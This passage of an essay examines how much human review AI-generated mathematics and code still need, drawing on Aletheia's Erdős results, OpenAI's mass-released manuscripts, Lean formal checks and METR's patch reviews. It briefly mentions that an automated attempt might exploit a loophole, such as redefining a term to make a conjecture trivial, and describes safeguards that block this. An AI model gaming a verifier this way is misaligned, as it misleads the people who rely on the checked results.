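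Reviewers also reject good work. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. The maintainers lacked their usual automated checks, and some of the disagreement was about style, so the other 32% weren't all reviewer errors. If reviewers did reject 32% of correct results, each correct result they accepted would take an average of 1.85 reviews instead of 1.26, and 5.4 attempts instead of 3.7. Scientific committees are also inconsistent. In experiments at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that another accepted.

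These figures support a lower estimate of what human review achieves, but they don't show that a model could replace it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure combining correctness, significance and evidence, while the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. However, two AI reviewers made the same criticism more often than two human reviewers did (21% against 3%), so a second human is likely to add more than a second model. If three people each catch 30% of errors independently, together they catch 66%, though this takes three times as much reading.

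Better selection could make the reviewer's job harder by making errors rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. A reviewer will probably stay alert when one result in five contains an error, but may not when only one in 500 does. Mixing in results with known errors, as the *BMJ* trial did, would show how many errors reviewers catch.

### From model copies to workers

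Forecasts of automated research often count each running copy of a model as a worker. If a correct result takes about four attempts, 24 copies do the work of six workers who always succeed, not counting the work of reviewing the attempts. Human researchers fail too, so a fair comparison reduces the count by less. If a person would need two attempts at the same task, the 24 copies do the work of 12 such people.

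Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five AI researchers to imagine a company that replaces each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which it counts as 900 times the cognitive labour. The copies are assumed to have the employees' skills, so one attempt by a copy is as good as one by a person. But if the company needs four attempts per task to match the reliability of an employee's checked work, the gain falls from 900 times to 225. The researchers expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck anyway, and failed attempts use it up too.

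Repeated sampling also deliberately duplicates work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double progress, because a second copy of the same idea is mostly worthless. Once one attempt has solved a problem, further correct attempts add little except confidence in the answer.

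Reviewers can set a tighter limit. A person who reviews for eight hours a day, at half an hour per result, can handle 16 results:

| Solve rate | Wrong attempts accepted | Attempts per day the reviewer can keep up with | Right results per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 47 | 12.7 |
| 5% | 10% | 114 | 5.1 |
| 5% | 1% | 294 | 13.2 |

Past these numbers, extra copies only lengthen the queue. Lijo calculates a similar limit for GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, where the time experts need to review each output limits GPT-5's speed-up to 3.6 times. If the experts also redo the work that fails, the speed-up falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. When OpenAI announced GDPval, it described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts.

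Even a perfect verifier would not eliminate human work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models human effort in AI-assisted work. In its model, automatic checking reduces the hours spent on review and correction, but someone still has to specify the new parts of each task, and the hours this takes grow in proportion to the size of the work.

### Models with scarce reviewers

Some recent models of AI-assisted work include error rates or reviewers' attention. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat a team as a queue. An AI-assisted task takes r hours to review, and if an error escapes, the repair comes back to the same people. When tasks arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour and one person handles them, the average wait before work starts on a task is

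λ · (mean of T²) / (2 · (1 − λ · mean of T))

where T is the human time per task. The square means that a few very long tasks can lengthen everyone's wait.

Suppose a task takes exactly one hour by hand. With AI, review takes 12 minutes, but one task in 20 also needs a ten-hour repair, so the average human time falls from 60 to 42 minutes. If 0.8 tasks arrive per hour, the average wait still rises from 2.0 to 4.8 hours. If 0.95 tasks arrive per hour, the queue is close to overload without AI, and using AI shortens the average wait from 9.5 to 7.4 hours. In the model, the best response to a long queue is to check fewer results and check them less thoroughly, so more errors escape when the team is busiest.

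*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models the same pressure more simply. When reviewers are fully occupied, the share of work they check equals their capacity divided by the volume that needs review, so ten times the volume cuts the share to a tenth. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that better accuracy may not offset higher volume. If applications to a review agency triple while its error rate halves, harmful approvals still rise by half. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that organisations will respond by deploying unverified work, because the cost of producing work falls faster than the cost of checking it.

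*The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models an editor who uses the visible scope of a paper as a sign of its quality when deciding how deeply to review it. When papers take less effort to write, that sign becomes less useful, because weaker researchers can more easily imitate stronger ones. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who rely on a summary of what most papers report. In this model, all AI-written papers give the same answer, and carefully researched ones are right with probability q. If the AI is wrong, the majority is still right as long as the AI-written share is below 1 − 1/(2q), which is 37.5% when q = 80%. Above that limit, the summary is wrong whenever the AI is, no matter how many papers it covers.

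None of these models can forecast reliably without measured error rates. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that little data exists on how often AI-introduced errors escape human review. They propose that AI companies record how many AI-generated outputs turn out to have defects at each level of review, and how many hours researchers spend on oversight. They rate the defect count as the hardest of their oversight measures to collect, because it requires tracking outputs long after approval.

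## What human reviewers found in machine-selected work

Since late 2025, several groups have reported on human reviews of work that an AI system or an automatic check had selected. In the best documented case, most of the selected proofs were wrong, but another step took reviewers longer than finding the errors.

### Google's search through 700 Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's website Erdős Problems collects more than a thousand questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its research agent, Aletheia, on the 700 that the site then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and has a language model check them. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what became of the answers:

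| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Valid proofs | 63 |
| Valid proofs that answered the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions | 5 |

The check cut the reading from 700 answers to 212. People still had to read about 16 answers for each of the 13 useful results, and 42 for each apparently new one. The team graded only the answers that passed, so nobody knows how many correct ones the check rejected. If all 488 rejected answers were wrong, the check accepted 22% of invalid proofs. If some were right, the rate was higher.

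The review had two stages. Most of the mathematicians who graded the answers first were not experts in the relevant fields. They worked quickly, which made their grading somewhat less accurate, and narrowed the pool to 27 candidates for a smaller group of specialists to review.

Of the 63 valid proofs, 50 answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. The prompts left out the definitions used on Bloom's website, so Aletheia often used another legitimate meaning of a technical term. In other cases, the website or Erdős himself had misstated the problem, which made it too easy. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75, which was fairly hard, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős's own published wording was flawed.

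Eight of the 13 useful answers were already in the literature. Aletheia had found the published solutions to five of these itself. For the other three, it wrote its own proofs, and reviewers later found earlier ones. A 1981 paper had answered problem 1089 in a passing remark, apparently without its authors noticing that they had solved it.

The longest and hardest step of the project was checking whether a solution was already known and whether it addressed the intended problem. During this step, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five. The team's experts thought none of the five would merit a research paper on its own.

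A perfect judge of proofs would have passed 63 answers, or about five for each useful result instead of 16, but people would still have had to do the slowest step for all 63.

Each problem got one final answer, so the study measures the verifier and gives little evidence about sampling. More attempts might have produced valid proofs for more problems, but they would probably have repeated many of the misreadings because they would all have started from the same incomplete prompt. A person would have to add the website's definitions to the prompt only once.

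Feng and colleagues published these counts partly because claims that AI speeds up science tend to rest on successes alone. Such claims leave out the hours people spend on wrong answers, subtle errors and literature searches.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was much larger. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). The model produced 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of those it tried. By OpenAI's count, it fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) gives these figures and estimates, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

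OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

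Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but the true error rate could be higher because nobody had audited a random sample. One mistake caused all three papers to fail. When results build on each other, a large collection can contain far fewer independent results than its size suggests.

A closer reading of a few papers found more errors. Shurui Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports a test of OSVerify on eleven of the preprints, all on prominent problems. OSVerify, described earlier, searches for errors and checks each one in separate steps. It found a nontrivial mistake in every paper, and experts confirmed the mistakes. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of them, although the main conclusions survived revision. Liu helped develop OSVerify, and the eleven papers were not a random sample, so the result can't be generalized to the other 711. But it shows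 that a proof can be wrong as written and still repairable, which a simple verdict of right or wrong doesn't capture.

In this release, OpenAI selected among problems, with roughly one attempt at each. It published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell whether further attempts would have solved more of the other 3,600 problems. The errors are therefore evidence about how OpenAI checked its papers, but not about how much repeated sampling would have added.

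### What people still had to check in the formal proofs

About 45% of the papers came with code for the proof checker Lean, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, explains what a reader must establish before relying on such code.

For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that all the code proved the main theorems. It had described the files only as code that accompanied the papers, and it seems to have published some of the files before they were finished.

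If the code does state the main theorem, someone has to read the statement, which can be quick. The blog gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this at once. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are dangerous, but this one would do little harm because no proof of a false statement would pass.

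For other theorems, the statement takes a lot of work to read. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Lean's main library. The company Axiom's formal classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, within a much larger body of AI-written code. When the post appeared in November 2026, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of those definitions. The strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

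Running the check can also be difficult. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and when the company asked the blog's author to examine it, his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and he declined to make any claim about the proof until the code had compiled on it.

On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, according to Xena, many of the papers still lacked systematic checks, though its author had no reason to expect the papers to fail.

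If a formal proof covers the main theorem, reviewers no longer have to follow the argument line by line. They still have to check that the formal statement has the intended meaning and that the result is new, because an accepted proof establishes neither (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *From Solvers to Research*). Those two checks were the longest and hardest step for Google's team.

### Proof search with an approved statement

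People can also check the formal statement before the search begins. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, did this for a benchmark of 68 open conjectures. They took 50 statements from a public collection, and a model translated the other 18 into Lean. Bloom reviewed each translation. A system solves a task by proving either the conjecture or its negation.

A program called Comparator then checks the submission. It accepts a proof only if the theorem matches the approved statement exactly, including every definition behind it. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, and Lean's kernel, the small program that tests each step, must recheck the whole proof. These precautions matter more as the number of attempts grows, because one attempt among thousands may exploit a loophole, such as redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial.

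With this arrangement, Bloom's work of checking a statement does not grow with the number of attempts, and nobody has to read the failed ones. But the benchmark does not measure how much repeated attempts would help, because each of the five AI systems tested made one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the conjectures, and the other four systems solved none.

An earlier project by Tsoukalas and colleagues, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, ran a formal proof-search agent on 353 statements of Erdős problems. Its counts look very different from Aletheia's:

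| | Aletheia | Formal proof search |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 problems | 353 statements |
| Passed the automatic check | 212 | 9 |
| Valid proofs | 63 | 9 |
| Answered the intended question | 13 | 4 clearly |

Mathematicians had about two formal results to interpret for each problem clearly resolved, compared with 16 written answers from Aletheia for each useful result. The systems and problem lists differed, so the comparison is rough.

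The nine statements belonged to seven problems, because the collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants. Problem 741 shows why people had to interpret the results. It asks about the density of certain sets of numbers, and "density" can mean several things. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third. The agent settled only a variant of problem 138. The timeline on the Lean website nevertheless lists the results, under May 2026, as proofs of nine Erdős problems.

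Formal search can also miss correct arguments, which these counts don't include. A model may find a correct argument but fail to express it in Lean, often because the argument uses standard results that nobody has yet added to Lean's library. The check then rejects the argument, so no person sees it.

### Referees for AI proofs

First Proof is a series of tests that use problems from mathematicians' own research, which they have solved but not published. The first round, in February 2026, had ten problems. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought that at least five of the proofs were probably right, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. The process had included exchanges with ChatGPT to verify the work,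 according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Google's Aletheia entered the same round, and a majority of assessors accepted six of its proofs.

For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and recruited thirty referees. Two or three referees read each of the 39 submissions without knowing where it came from. Submissions for 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade.

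The 7 out of 10 figure measures coverage when four systems each make about one attempt per problem and people verify the results. Verification took 78 to 117 referee reports, or 11 to 17 per solved problem. A passing grade depended on novelty, exposition and citations as well as the validity of the proof, and referees could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed paper.

Refereeing larger collections at this rate would be hard. With two or three reports each, the roughly 400 OpenAI manuscripts without Lean code would need 800 to 1,200 reports. First Proof also chose problems with short proofs, so other manuscripts could take longer to referee.

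A model might take over some of this work. Sun (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, using 21 proofs from First Proof that experts had already judged, ten of them invalid. An ordinary model judge that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten. The two it missed contained false mathematical claims that looked rigorous, on subjects where the model's knowledge was weak.

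Sun's alternative makes the model expand every step of the proof and give a source for each outside result it uses. If the model can't complete a step, the proof does not pass. This method rejected all 10 invalid proofs but also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. One of these failed because the model did not assume that a certain kind of group can be written as matrices, which specialists take for granted.

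This trade-off is good for repeated sampling if other valid attempts are available. But the sample is very small, and ten rejections out of ten are compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 26%. The method would also tend to reject every proof that relies on the same unstated convention, so generating more such proofs would not help.

### Right solutions that a verifier could miss

People seldom discover false rejections, because they usually read only the work that a verifier accepts. FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, contains about 50 unsolved problems whose solutions are concrete objects, such as graphs or polynomials. Mathematicians supply the problems, and each problem has its own program for checking solutions. In July 2026, the organisers removed two problems because the programs for them might fail to recognise correct solutions.

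According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four attempts per problem. If the program accepts a solution, a mathematician must confirm it before it counts towards the main results, so extra attempts give people more to read only if one passes. On the two faulty problems, however, the program might have rejected a correct solution four times without a mathematician seeing it.

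The organisers estimate that between 10% and 40% of the other problems have no solution of the required form. A long series of failures could therefore mean that the generator is too weak, the verifier is faulty or no solution exists. A person has to investigate to find out which, and this work can grow with the number of problems tried even if no solution is accepted.

### Patches that pass the tests

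Software maintainers want a patch to work, but they also have to maintain the code afterwards. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and decided whether they would merge each one. The same maintainers approved only 68% of human-written patches. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

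The adjustment divides the approval rate for AI patches by the 68% rate for human ones. Before the adjustment, the maintainers approved about a third of the passing AI patches. Their objections included poor code quality, failure to fix the problem, and breaking other code. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments, so some of the rejected patches may have needed only small changes.

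An earlier METR study, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), found an even larger gap on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, but none of the patches that METR reviewed was ready to merge. The usual problems were missing tests, poor formatting and poor general code quality. The study was small, and the model it tested is now old.

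In both studies, the verifier was a set of tests that removed patches that visibly failed, and people had to judge everything the tests did not measure. Generating more patches per task would yield a passing patch for more tasks, but there is no reason to expect maintainers to approve a larger share of the passing patches. Stronger tests, like those that Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote, would remove some of the bad patches, but finding problems with structure or style would require another kind of check or a human reviewer.

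Data from companies looks more favourable at first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise.

This is consistent with METR's findings. METR's maintainers judged patches before any revision, but people had already accepted the changes that were later reverted, so review and revision may have removed most of the faults in between. Because the number of changes doubled while the share reverted stayed constant, the number of reverted changes also about doubled. Reversals also miss faults that nobody noticed or that someone fixed with a later change. The result is encouraging about quality at higher volume, but it doesn't measure how many attempts developers discarded,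 so it can't show what sampling contributed.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That figure combines different kinds of work, since it would count both an engineer who chose the approach and one who rewrote half of the code. Better selection among finished patches might save the second engineer time, but the first would still have to decide what the patches should do.
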